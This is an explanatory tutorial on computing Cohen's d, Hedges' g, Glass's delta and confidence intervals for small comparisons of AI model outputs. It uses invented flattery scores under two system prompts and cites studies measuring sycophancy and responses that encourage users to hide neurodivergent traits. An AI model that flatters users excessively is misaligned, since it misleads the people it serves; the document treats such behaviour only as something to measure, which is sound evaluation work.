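# Effect sizes, Cohen's d and confidence intervals in small comparisons of AI behaviour

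## What is compared when machine outputs are compared, and what is an effect size?

An effect size is a number that states how large a difference or a relationship is. If people lose 5 kilograms on one diet and 3 on another, the 2-kilogram difference is an effect size. So is the same difference converted to a unit that can also express results measured in other ways. Psychologists and medical researchers have long reported effect sizes, and people who study the behaviour of AI systems now do too, because they ask similar questions, such as whether one model flatters its users more than another, or whether a model refuses more requests after a developer rewrites its instructions, and how many more.

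A study of this kind compares two conditions. These may be two language models (programs that generate text) or one model under two system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. The researcher sends prompts to both conditions and scores each response, or output. A person can rate the output, a program can count something in it, or a second model can judge it. Some scores are only yes or no, such as whether the model refused.

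Medical researchers make the simplest kind of comparison, in which several models answer the same questions and experts score the answers. Ünyılmaz (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy and communication quality of large language models*, put twelve questions that families ask about Ewing sarcoma, a rare bone cancer, to each of five chatbots. Two orthopaedic surgeons scored every answer from 1 to 4 without knowing which model had written it. ChatGPT averaged 3.17 and Gemini 2.08, over twelve answers each. *Comparing Chinese-language large language models for caregiver questions* covers 31 questions about a childhood hip disorder. Experts gave DeepSeek-R1's answers an average score of 4.70 and ChatGPT-4o's an average of 3.69.

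*How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026) compared system prompts. Two models answered 24 prompts with no system prompt, with one that described the user as neurodivergent (autistic, for example), and with one that also gave instructions on how to adapt. Four user profiles brought the total to 576 outputs. Programs counted headings and measured length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The full instructions made responses 83.8 tokens longer on average. Two judge models scored, from 0 to 4, how far each response encouraged users to hide their traits. For Claude, that score fell from 0.56 without a system prompt to 0.31 with the full instructions. Judge models can be less reliable than a program that counts headings. The two judges agreed well enough on only two of six such scales, and Gupta and Buryi treat the other four as exploratory.

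### Why outputs vary

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature, T, controls how random this draw is. The software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 these become 0.94 and 0.06, and at temperature 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token. Because each token depends on the ones before it, one unusual draw early in a response can change everything that follows.

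Temperature 0 should therefore give the same output every time, but in practice it often does not. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) asked one model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the server handles requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Batch size changes the order of the arithmetic and so the rounding errors. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical.

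How much variation between outputs matters for a comparison depends on the size of the effect. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate AI agents in commerce, reports that its four largest effects from single outputs were 251, 191, 270 and 204 on its welfare measure. With three new outputs for each case and condition, those effects became 83.7, −68.3, 0 and 135. The average dropped from 229 to 37.6, even though the temperature was only 0.2. Some of that drop was to be expected, because picking the largest of many noisy results also picks the luckiest. A large, consistent effect is more likely to hold up when outputs are regenerated. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three models rewrite personal stories and measured the change in style, then repeated this on 50 stories at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0. Outputs varied more at the higher temperatures,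 but the style shifted in the same directions.

The choice of prompts is the other source of variation. In Ünyılmaz's study, the surgeons gave Grok a 2 on eleven of the twelve questions and a 4 on the last, which asked how families can provide emotional support. Without that question, Grok's average would have been 2.00 instead of 2.17. A different set of twelve questions could have given a different average, even if Grok always gave the same answer to the same question.

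### Why samples stay small

More prompts and more outputs would average out much of this variation, and a short chatbot reply costs very little to generate. Scoring is often the expensive part. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers calculate in advance how many cases they need. They add that the available cases, time and money limit that number, and that the need for human review can drive those limits. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional work, experts spent more than an hour on average on each comparison. The researchers also trained a model to do the grading. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, so the cheaper grader is slightly less accurate.

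Agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, are expensive to run. The technology news site The Decoder reported work by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) finding that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a human expert an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. AISI's *Optimal stopping* adds that new models now arrive so quickly that evaluators have less time to run these longer tests. For *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), running every combination of test, agent and method three times would have taken 96 runs and cost about $7,500. The researchers repeated the baselines and nine of the other combinations, and ran the remaining fifteen once.

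A study can have many runs in total but few in each group. *Read and Ignore* (2026) reports 2,400 agent runs of up to 50 turns each, spread over ten models, four conditions and four domains, which leaves 15 runs for each combination. Researchers limit repetition even when outputs are short. In *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how AI systems reply to people who disclose coercive control, each system received each of 72 prompts seven times. The researchers chose that number to balance stable estimates against the cost of the calls.

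### An invented data set, and the words for describing it

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model flatters users more under system prompt A than under system prompt B. The researcher sends the model ten prompts under A and ten different prompts under B, and collects one output for each. A judge model then scores each output for flattery from 0 (none) to 100. Real studies use similar scales. *Steering at the Source* (2026), for example, uses a judge to score sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement, praise and validation, from 0 to 100. The scores below are made up.

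| System prompt | Flattery scores of the ten outputs | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46, 51, 54, 59, 62, 62, 65, 70, 73, 78 | 62 | 10 |
| B | 36, 39, 45, 51, 51, 57, 57, 63, 69, 72 | 54 | 12 |

No two outputs share a prompt, so each one counts as an observation, meaning an independent data point. Each condition has ten observations (n = 10). The mean is the sum of the scores divided by n, which is 620 / 10 = 62 for A and 540 / 10 = 54 for B.

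The standard deviation (SD) describes how far single observations typically lie from their mean:

SD = √[ Σ(score − mean)² / (n − 1) ]

Σ means "add up over all the scores". Under A the lowest score is 16 points below the mean, the next is 11 below, and so on up to the highest, which is 16 above. The squares of these ten distances add up to 900. Dividing by 9 gives a variance of 100, and the square root of the variance is the SD, 10. Under B the squares add up to 1,296, so the variance is 144 and the SD is 12. In both conditions six of the ten scores fall within one SD of the mean.

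The formula divides by n − 1 because it measures distances from the sample's own mean, which is always a little closer to the scores than the true mean is. Dividing by n would make the spread look too small. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* explains that anyone who knows the mean and nine of the ten scores can work out the tenth, so only nine scores carry independent information.

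The standard error (SE) answers a different question. If the researcher repeated the whole study with ten fresh prompts, the mean under A would not come out at exactly 62 again. The SE estimates how far it would typically vary from one repetition to the next:

SE of a mean = SD / √n

The SE is 10 / √10, or about 3.2 points, for A and 12 / √10, or about 3.8, for B. So a single output under A typically lies about 10 points from the mean, while the mean of ten outputs typically lies only about 3 points from the true mean. With 1,000 outputs under A, the SD would still be about 10, because the outputs would be as varied as before, but the SE would shrink to about 0.3. Habibzadeh (2025) makes the same distinction in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, where the SD reflects the dispersion of the data and the SE reflects the precision of the mean.

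People often confuse the SD and the SE, partly because papers report both as a number after a "±" sign. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* lists this mistake among the most frequent data-entry errors in combining published results. It matters most for effect sizes calculated by dividing by the SD. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, a critique of meta-analyses in sports science, describes a group of athletes who raised their average squat from 123 to 148 kilograms. The SD was 7.7 kilograms, which gives a standardised effect of 3.1, but an earlier review had mistakenly used the SE of 1.7 kilograms and arrived at 14.1. In a study with ten outputs per condition, the same mistake would make an effect look about three times too large, since √10 is about 3.2, and the inflation grows with the sample size.

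Even if system prompts A and B influenced the model identically, two samples of ten outputs would nearly always have slightly different means, because of the sampling variation that the SE measures. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no true difference. The four repeated effects in *When Guardrails Look Effective* provide an example. If the two conditions did not truly differ, each effect could as easily have had the opposite sign. Half of all the ways to assign plus and minus signs to the four numbers give an average at least as far from zero as the observed 37.6, so p = 0.50. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A low p-value does not measure the size of a difference or prove that it is real.

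One way to state the size of an effect is the raw difference between the two means, in the units of the measure, such as Gupta and Buryi's 83.8 tokens. This is easy to grasp when the units mean something to the reader, but less useful for comparing several measures, such as van Nuenen's thirteen, which included comma frequency, word length and the density of first-person pronouns. A standardised difference divides the raw difference by a standard deviation (SD), so the result is in standard deviations instead of commas or points. The best-known version, Cohen's d, uses a single SD pooled from both conditions.

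In the invented data, the model's outputs scored 62 for flattery under system prompt A and 54 under system prompt B, on a scale that runs to 100, so the raw difference is 8 points.

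## How is Cohen's d computed with the pooled standard deviation?

A raw difference of 8 points means little until the reader knows how much the scores vary anyway. If flattery scores under each system prompt typically lay 2 points from their mean, the two sets of outputs would hardly overlap. If they typically lay 40 points from it, a single output would reveal almost nothing about which prompt the model had received. Cohen's d takes this into account through the pooled SD in its denominator:

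d = (m₁ − m₂) / sₚ

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two means. The pooled SD, sₚ, combines the SDs of the two conditions (s₁ and s₂) according to their numbers of observations (n₁ and n₂):

sₚ = √[ ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) ]

Jacob Cohen proposed *d* in the 1960s, and researchers usually cite the 1988 edition of *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences*. Hedges (1981), in *Distribution Theory for Glass's Estimator of Effect Size and Related Estimators*, worked out how the estimate varies between samples and showed that it tends to overestimate the true effect when samples are small. Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau (2018), in *A review of effect sizes and their confidence intervals, Part I*, compare later versions of the measure.

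### The invented data, step by step

Each condition has ten observations, and the variances are 100 under system prompt A and 144 under B:

pooled variance = (9 × 100 + 9 × 144) / 18 = 2,196 / 18 = 122

sₚ = √122 = 11.05

d = 8 / 11.05 = 0.72

The mean flattery score under A is therefore 0.72 SDs higher than under B. If the judge model had scored from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100, the raw difference would be 0.8 and the pooled SD 1.105, but d would still be 0.72. This is why researchers who combine studies rely on d. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric standardized mean difference and its application to meta-analysis*, give the example of depression questionnaires, where one common scale runs to 63 and some versions of another run past 80, so a drop of 5 points does not mean the same thing on both.

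The formula averages variances rather than SDs because a variance multiplied by n − 1 is the sum of the squared distances from the mean. Those sums were 900 under A and 1,296 under B. Pooling adds them and divides by the degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information behind them, which is 18 here (nine for each condition). Averaging the two SDs would give 11.00, which is close enough here, but for SDs of 5 and 20 it would give 12.5, while pooling two groups of equal size gives 14.6. A sample variance is also correct on average over many repetitions of a study, while a sample SD tends to be slightly low.

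The pooled SD uses each score's distance from the mean of its own condition. Taking the SD of all twenty scores together would give 11.51, because the 8-point gap between the conditions would be counted as ordinary spread. That would lower d to 0.70, and the error would grow with the size of the effect.

Weighting each variance by n − 1 gives more influence to the condition with more observations, since a larger sample estimates the spread more accurately. With 30 outputs under A and 10 under B, the variance under A gets a weight of 29/38 and the variance under B gets 9/38.

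Pooling assumes that the two conditions have the same true variance, so the sample variances of 100 and 144 are both imprecise estimates of it. Samples of ten often differ this much even when the true variances are equal. If the assumption holds, combining the two gives the most precise estimate of the common variance, as Hedges points out.

Anything that makes scores vary within a condition increases the pooled SD, including inconsistent scoring. Hedges shows that measurement error lowers d. Suppose the judge model sometimes gives the same output different scores, and that this accounts for 22 of the 122 units of pooled variance. A perfectly consistent judge would then produce a pooled SD of 10 and a d of 0.80 from the same outputs. Two laboratories could therefore report different values of d for the same behaviour just because one used a noisier judge.

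### Checking a published d against its p-value

The t-test, the standard test for a difference between two means, uses the same ingredients. It divides the raw difference by the SE of that difference. For two independent means, the squared SEs (each a variance divided by n) add up. With a pooled SD, the SE of the difference is therefore

sₚ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Dividing the raw difference by sₚ gives d, so t is d divided by the remaining part, √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). When both conditions have n observations, that part equals √(2/n), and

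t = d × √(n/2)

In the invented data, t = 0.724 × √5 = 1.62, which gives a p-value of about 0.12 with 18 degrees of freedom. With forty outputs per condition and the same means and SDs, d would still be 0.72, but t would double to 3.24.

Since d, n and p depend on one another, a reader can check whether a published set of them is possible. Suppose a paper reports d = 0.72 and p = 0.01 for ten outputs per condition. At 18 degrees of freedom, p = 0.01 requires t = 2.88, which corresponds to d = 1.29. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the researchers used a different denominator or a different test. A reader can also use this check to spot a d computed with the SE instead of the SD. In the invented data, that mistake would give d = 2.29, which implies t = 5.1 and a p-value far below 0.001, but the test gives p = 0.12.

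*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which a language model gives a wrong answer even though it assigned a substantial probability to the right one. A right answer can often begin in several ways, such as "Saint" or "St". The researchers recorded the highest probability that the model gave to any one of these beginnings, and compared it between wrong and right answers. For one small model, with 9 wrong answers and 12 right ones, they report a d of 1.45 and a p-value of 0.005. The formula gives t = 1.45 / √(1/9 + 1/12) = 3.29, and so a p-value of about 0.004, close to the published one.

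The published d in that table is negative because the researchers subtracted the mean for right answers from the mean for wrong answers. The sign of d depends only on the order of subtraction, so researchers should report which condition came first.

### Why d runs high in small samples

The pooled SD is an estimate, and in a small study it can be far too low or far too high. Because d divides by the SD, an SD that is too low raises d more than an SD that is too high by the same amount lowers it. Suppose the true difference is 8 points and the true SD is 10, so the true d is 0.80. A study that finds an SD of 7 gets a d of 1.14, and one that finds an SD of 13 gets 0.62. The two SDs average 10, but the two values of d average 0.88. With fewer observations, the SD varies more between studies, and d overestimates the true effect by more on average.

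Hedges calculated the exact size of this bias and the factor that removes it. The exact factor involves the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole, but a simple approximation is almost as good:

g = d × [1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂ − 2) − 1)]

Most authors now call the result Hedges' g. For the invented data the factor is 1 − 3/71, or 0.958, so g = 0.69.

| Observations per condition | Degrees of freedom | Correction factor | Average excess of d |
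|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 5 | 8 | 0.90 | 11% |
| 10 | 18 | 0.96 | 4% |
| 20 | 38 | 0.98 | 2% |

The correction matters most when researchers average many small comparisons, which is common in evaluations that run a few outputs for each of many models or tasks. Averaging reduces random error but not bias. With three outputs per condition, the average d would be about 25% above the true value, and adding more comparisons would make the estimate look more precise without reducing this bias. Researchers should therefore correct each d before averaging. The correction multiplies d by a number below 1, so it also reduces the variance of the estimates, by about 36% with three outputs per condition.

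Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau recommend g in every case, although they call the difference between g and d negligible with more than 20 observations per group. With ten per group, the correction lowers d by only 0.03 in the invented data. This correction makes the average over many studies correct, but it can't fix the estimate from a single study that happened to draw unusual outputs. The proof assumes that scores are normally distributed (in a bell curve) with the same true variance in both conditions.

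### When one condition is erratic and the other is steady

Models often differ in how consistent they are. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models write texts in languages in which they are not very proficient, such as Aymara and Bemba, and measured the proportion of unique words in each text. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell into heavy repetition in 22.3% of its texts, GPT-4.1 in 5.8%, and Claude Opus 4 in none. The researchers report a Cohen's d of 1.49 between Gemini and Claude for the proportion of unique words, compared with 0.08 when the models wrote in English. A model that falls into heavy repetition in a fifth of its texts probably has a much larger SD than one that never does. If so, the pooled SD lies between the two models' SDs and describes neither model well.

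Where the pooled SD falls between the two models' SDs depends on how many outputs each model produced. Suppose model A is erratic, with an SD of 20, model B is steady, with an SD of 5, and their means are 8 points apart. With 10 outputs from each, the pooled SD is 14.6 and d is 0.55. With 30 outputs from A and 10 from B, A's SD gets more weight, so the pooled SD rises to 17.6 and d falls to 0.45. With 10 from A and 30 from B, the pooled SD is 10.7 and d is 0.75. The models behave identically in all three cases, so d changes only because of the sample sizes the researcher chose.

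Delacre, Lakens and colleagues (2021), in *Why Hedges' g∗s based on the non-pooled standard deviation should be reported*, describe the same pattern in general terms. Pooling makes d too small when the larger group is more variable, and too large when the smaller group is. They add that equal variances are rarely realistic and conclude that researchers should abandon both the pooled d and its corrected version. Shi and colleagues go further and call Cohen's d "meaningless" when the true variances differ, because there is then no common SD to estimate.

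For the t-test, the usual remedy is Welch's version, which calculates the SE from each condition's own variance, as √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), and lowers the degrees of freedom to match. Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017) argue for using it by default, because it controls false positives better when variances differ and loses little when they don't. In the invented data, both versions give t = 1.62, and the degrees of freedom fall only from 18 to 17.4.

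The check on published numbers works differently when the p-values come from Welch's test. Yeom and colleagues use that test for their p-values but calculate d with a pooled SD. For another of their models, with 34 wrong answers and 12 right ones, d is 1.01. The formula for equal variances converts this to a p-value of about 0.004, but the published one is 0.033. The gap appears because the right answers, the smaller group, had an SD roughly 1.7 times that of the wrong answers, so it doesn't imply a mistake.

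The opposite happened in the comparison they discuss most, which has 128 wrong answers and 840 right ones. The mean probability was 0.26 for the wrong answers and 0.78 for the right ones, with d = 2.98 and a Welch t of 47.6. A d of 2.98 implies an ordinary t of only about 31. Solving the two formulas together gives an SD of roughly 0.10 for the wrong answers and 0.18 for the right ones. Since the right answers are both more numerous and more variable, the pooled SD is almost entirely their SD.

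### Glass's delta and the non-pooled average

The education researcher Gene Glass proposed dividing by the SD of the control group alone, which gives the effect size now called Glass's delta. It suits comparisons with a natural baseline, such as a model with no system prompt. The treatment cannot affect the control group's SD, so the differences for all new prompts are divided by the same number. Hedges reports that Glass's argument concerned studies that compare several treatments with one control. If each comparison pooled its own SD, two treatments with identical means could get different effect sizes.

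The main objection to delta is that many comparisons have no obvious control. When a researcher compares two models, either could be the baseline, and the choice can change delta a great deal. In the invented data, delta is 0.80 with the SD from A and 0.67 with the SD from B. In the main comparison by Yeom and colleagues, it would be about 2.8 with the right answers as the control and 5.2 with the wrong ones. Delta also ignores half the information about spread, so its small-sample bias is larger. With ten observations in the control group, there are only nine degrees of freedom, and the correction factor falls from 0.96 to 0.91.

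Delacre and colleagues recommend instead the square root of the plain average of the two variances, √[(s₁² + s₂²)/2], with Hedges' correction. This measure, which they call g∗ and pair with Welch's t-test, does not assume equal variances and does not change when one group grows. They compared the candidates by simulating 100,000 data sets for each of 1,008 scenarios. Delta did well or badly depending on conditions that a researcher cannot control, while g∗ performed best overall. When scores followed a normal distribution, the average error of every corrected measure was below 3% of the true effect. With skewed scores, all the measures were less accurate.

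Critics of the non-pooled average object that it is the SD of an artificial population, halfway between the two conditions, that produced none of the outputs. Shi and colleagues point out that Hedges' correction is exact for a single variance or a pooled one, but only approximate for an average of two unequal variances. They find that a noticeable bias remains unless samples are large enough, and they propose using the geometric mean of the two SDs, √(s₁ × s₂), which has an exact correction.

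The simulations by Delacre and colleagues do not settle this for very small studies, because their smallest groups had 20 observations. For a comparison of ten outputs with ten, though, the remaining bias is probably a minor concern beside the choice of denominator itself:

| Denominator | SDs of 10 and 12, ten outputs each | SDs of 20 and 5, with 10 and 30 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled SD (Cohen's d) | 0.72 | 0.75 |
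| Square root of the average variance | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| SD of condition A (Glass's delta) | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| SD of condition B (Glass's delta) | 0.67 | 1.60 |
| Geometric mean of the SDs | 0.73 | 0.80 |

All these figures use a raw difference of 8 points and don't include Hedges' correction. The choice of SD hardly matters when the SDs are similar, but d ranges from 0.40 to 1.60 when one is four times the other.

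Researchers who generate their own outputs can avoid part of the problem by collecting the same number from each condition, which makes the pooled SD and the non-pooled average identical. Yeom and colleagues could not do this because they sorted answers into groups after the model had given them. When the groups are unequal and the SDs clearly differ, the non-pooled average is the safer general choice, and delta is a good one if the baseline is obvious and its spread is the natural point of reference. With either choice, both SDs still need to be reported, because a change in spread, such as a new system prompt making a model four times as erratic, is a finding in its own right that no version of d measures.

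### Naming the denominator

Authors use the same labels for different formulas. In the 1981 paper, Hedges wrote g for the uncorrected estimate and gave the corrected one a separate symbol, but most authors now use "Hedges' g" for the corrected estimate. *Effect sizes of the differences between means without assuming the variance equality* (2019) gives Hedges' g and Cohen's d the same uncorrected formula. *Effect Size (ES)*, a teaching page from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, uses a third convention. It divides the summed squares by the total number of observations for Cohen's d and by n₁ + n₂ − 2 for Hedges' g. For the invented data, this convention gives a d of 0.76 and a g of 0.72, while the more common one gives 0.72 and 0.69.

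Research on AI has the same problem. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) states that it uses Hedges' g and prints the corrected formula, but labels the result d, so anyone who applied Hedges' correction to its values would correct them twice. Some versions of d differ by much more than a few per cent. Shieh's d, which Delacre and colleagues review, is half the size of Cohen's d when the groups have equal sizes and variances, which would be 0.36 in the invented data. When both conditions receive the same prompts, there are other possible denominators, including the SD of the differences between paired scores.

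Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau ask researchers to state unambiguously which formula they used. A few words are enough, such as "d = 0.72, using the pooled SD of 11.05". If the report also gives both means, both SDs and both sample sizes, a reader can compute any of the other versions of d. A statistics note from the University of Geneva says that it is "a rare practice" to report a suitably adjusted d alongside Welch's t-test, which does not assume equal variances.

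## What does a confidence interval add, and how is it computed for a small sample?

The invented study found a raw difference of 8 points and a d of 0.72, but fresh prompts would have given somewhat different numbers. An effect size alone doesn't show how different they might be. A confidence interval adds a range around the estimate, computed by a procedure with a known success rate, called its coverage. Over many repetitions of a study, a 95% procedure produces ranges that contain the true value 95% of the time.

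### The interval for a raw difference

For the difference between two means, the interval is

difference ± multiplier × SE of the difference

In the invented data, the SE of the difference is 11.05 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 4.94 points. If the researcher knew the true SD, the multiplier would be 1.96, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 SDs of its centre. But the SD is estimated from a few outputs, and when the estimate is too low, an interval built with 1.96 is too narrow. The t distribution allows for this with heavier tails, which make the multiplier larger. The multiplier is 2.10 with 18 degrees of freedom, and would be 2.78 with three outputs per condition and 1.98 with fifty.

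The interval therefore extends 2.10 × 4.94 = 10.4 points on either side of 8, from −2.4 to 18.4. Welch's version gives the same limits to one decimal place.

This result means that if system prompt A makes the model flatter less than B does, the difference is probably no more than about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The study can't rule out that the prompts have the same effect, or that A produces 18 points more flattery than B does. A researcher who reports only "not significant, p = 0.12" leaves out that last possibility, and a reader may conclude that the prompts don't differ.

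A 95% confidence interval comes from the same calculation as the p-value and contains exactly the values of the true difference that a t-test would not reject at the 0.05 level. Here p is above 0.05, so the interval includes zero, but it also shows which other values the test would not reject. Values near 8 fit the data better than values near either end.

### An approximate interval for d

Dividing the limits of this interval by the pooled SD would not give a correct interval for d, because it would treat 11.05 as the true SD. An interval for d has to allow for error in the pooled SD as well as in the means. The usual approximation for the SE of d does this with two terms:

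SE_d = √[ (n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₂)) ]

The term without d reflects uncertainty about the means. The term with d² reflects uncertainty about the pooled SD, which matters more when the effect is large. For the invented data:

SE_d = √(20/100 + 0.525/40) = √0.213 = 0.46

The interval is 0.72 ± 1.96 × 0.46, or about −0.18 to 1.63. The true d could be slightly negative or more than twice the estimate.

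Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau compared seven formulas for the variance of d. This one did worst in small samples. With 3 to 20 observations per group, it underestimated the variance by about 19% on average, while with 20 to 100 per group the error was only about 2%. They recommend the full formula that Hedges derived in 1981, which gives an SE of 0.49 for the invented data instead of 0.46.

Even with a better SE, an interval of the form "d plus or minus something" relies on d varying symmetrically. When the true effect is positive, the distribution of d has a longer right tail, because underestimating the pooled SD raises d by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

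### The exact method

The exact method uses the distribution that d really follows when scores are normal and the two conditions have the same true SD. If the true d is zero, the t statistic follows the ordinary t distribution. If the true d is some other value, δ, the t statistic follows a noncentral t distribution, which is shifted and skewed. The size of the shift depends on the noncentrality parameter, λ. With n outputs in each condition,

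λ = δ × √(n/2)

so with ten per condition λ is 2.236 times the true d. The method searches for the values of λ that could plausibly have produced the observed t:

1. Calculate t from the data. Here it is 1.62, with 18 degrees of freedom.
2. For the lower limit, try smaller and smaller values of λ until only 2.5% of studies would give a t of 1.62 or more. This happens at λ = −0.43.
3. For the upper limit, try larger values until only 2.5% of studies would give a t of 1.62 or less. This happens at λ = 3.63.
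4. Divide both by 2.236 to get back to the scale of d. The interval runs from −0.19 to 1.62.

Statistical software does the search almost instantly. For the invented data, the exact interval is nearly the same as the approximate one. The two differ more when samples are smaller and effects are larger. For a d of 3 with five outputs per condition, the approximate interval is 1.2 to 4.8 and the exact interval is 1.1 to 4.9.

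Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau tested a simpler variant that needs no search. It takes the noncentral t distribution for the observed effect and cuts 2.5% off each end. For Hedges' g in simulated studies with four observations per group, its intervals were on average 8% longer than the range that contained 95% of the estimates, while symmetrical intervals were 24% to 37% too long with the better standard error formulas. With more than 20 observations per group, the methods were equivalent.

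Papers may call either variant "noncentral" or "exact", but the two can give different intervals. The simpler variant gives an interval of −0.16 to 1.79 when applied to d in the invented data. Its coverage can fall to about 86% with five observations per group, whereas the search method has 95% coverage at any sample size. Applying the simpler variant to g instead raises its coverage to 93% or 94% in small samples. A researcher can report g as the best single estimate and still use the search method on d for the interval.

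The "exact" interval also assumes that scores are normally distributed, with the same variance in both conditions. Flattery scores that pile up at 0 are not normal, and one system prompt may make scores vary more than another. Ten outputs per condition are too few to check either assumption reliably.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap resamples the data instead of assuming normality. The software draws ten scores at random from the ten scores under system prompt A, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some scores appear twice or more, and on average about a third do not appear. The software does the same for B and calculates the difference between the two new means. It repeats this about 10,000 times and discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the differences. The range of the remaining differences is the percentile interval, which for the invented data is about −1.2 to 17.2.

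The same steps work for medians, ratios and other statistics that have no convenient SE formula, so Krishnamachari (2026) recommends the bootstrap as the default in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineers and computer scientists. The exception is samples with fewer than about eight observations, for which Krishnamachari prefers the t interval if the data are roughly normal.

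With ten observations per group, the bootstrap interval is still too narrow. It is about 12% shorter than the t interval of −2.4 to 18.4 from the same twenty scores. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) gives two reasons. Resampling treats the sample as if it were the whole population, which in effect divides the squared distances by n instead of n − 1. The percentile method also lacks the larger multiplier from the t distribution. Together, these make a 95% interval for a single mean of ten normal observations miss the true value 4.8% of the time on each side instead of 2.5%, so its coverage is about 90%. For the difference between two means of ten, the same calculation gives about 92%.

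Many people use the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones, which Hesterberg calls "backward". Even for strongly skewed data, the t interval was more accurate than the bootstrap percentile interval in samples of up to 34 observations, though neither was good.

The percentile interval for d is also biased upward. A resample repeats some scores and omits others, so its SD is usually lower than that of the original data, which tends to make d larger. In the invented data, the resampled values of d average about 0.78, compared with the observed 0.72. Cohen's d already overestimates the true effect in small samples, so the interval contains the bias twice.

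Some versions of the bootstrap do better. For a mean of ten observations, Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval discards 0.86% of the resampled means at each end instead of 2.5%. The bootstrap t, which had the best overall coverage in Hesterberg's simulations, calculates a t statistic for every resample and uses the spread of those statistics in place of the standard t table. The popular BCa method (bias-corrected and accelerated) adjusts for bias and skew, but its intervals still tend to be too narrow for small samples.

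Generating more resamples does not help with any of this. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026), a study of how to adjust a model without access to its internal workings, states that its 10,000 resamples determine how precisely the software locates the percentiles, but the sample size is still the number of test questions, which is 45 in one case.

The bootstrap also fails when the data contain no variation. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), which tests methods for comparing language models, notes that both the bootstrap and the t interval can shrink to zero width when every observed difference is zero. Eight identical results do not prove that the next one will be the same. Percentages near 0% or 100% often cause this problem and need other methods. The software must also resample the units the study treats as independent, which are often prompts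 rather than single outputs.

### How many outputs give a useful interval?

The formula for the SE of d shows in advance how precise a study will be. If the observed d is 0.5 and both conditions have the same number of outputs, the approximate intervals are as follows:

| Outputs per condition | Margin on either side of d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±1.26 | −0.76 to 1.76 |
| 10 | ±0.89 | −0.39 to 1.39 |
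| 20 | ±0.63 | −0.13 to 1.13 |
| 50 | ±0.40 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| 100 | ±0.28 | 0.22 to 0.78 |
| 200 | ±0.20 | 0.30 to 0.70 |

The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many outputs. With five or ten outputs per condition, an observed d of 0.5 is compatible with a substantial effect in either direction. The interval around that d first excludes zero at about 32 outputs per condition, and at 200 it still runs from 0.30 to 0.70.

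Rearranging the formula gives the number of outputs per condition for a chosen margin, w:

n = (1.96 / w)² × (2 + d²/4)

For a margin of 0.25 around an expected d of 0.5, n = 61.5 × 2.06, or 127 outputs per condition. The expected d makes little difference to n unless it is large. For a d of 2, the same margin requires 185 outputs per condition.

Planning a sample size is easier in raw units when those units mean something. The margin for a raw difference is the multiplier times the pooled SD times √(2/n). If the researcher wants to know the difference in flattery to within 5 points and the SD is 11.05, each condition needs 39 outputs. But this SD is uncertain because it comes from a pilot study of only twenty outputs. A 95% interval for the true SD runs from about 8.3 to 16.3, so the required number per condition could be as low as 23 or as high as about 84. One remedy is to plan with a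 value from the upper part of that interval for the SD.

### What "95%" means

The 95% is how often the procedure produces an interval that contains the true difference, not the probability that a particular interval contains it. If a thousand researchers each ran the flattery study with fresh prompts, about 950 of their intervals would contain the true difference. The interval from −2.4 to 18.4 either contains it or does not.

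Many people mistakenly believe that the true value has a 95% probability of lying inside the 95% confidence interval they calculated. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2014), Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues gave 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology six false statements about an interval from 0.1 to 0.4. One was that the true mean had a 95% probability of lying between those limits. Respondents endorsed about 3.5 of the six on average, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Confidence intervals? More like confusion intervals*. Critics replied that some of the statements are true under a looser reading, but a later study that included correct statements found much the same confusion.

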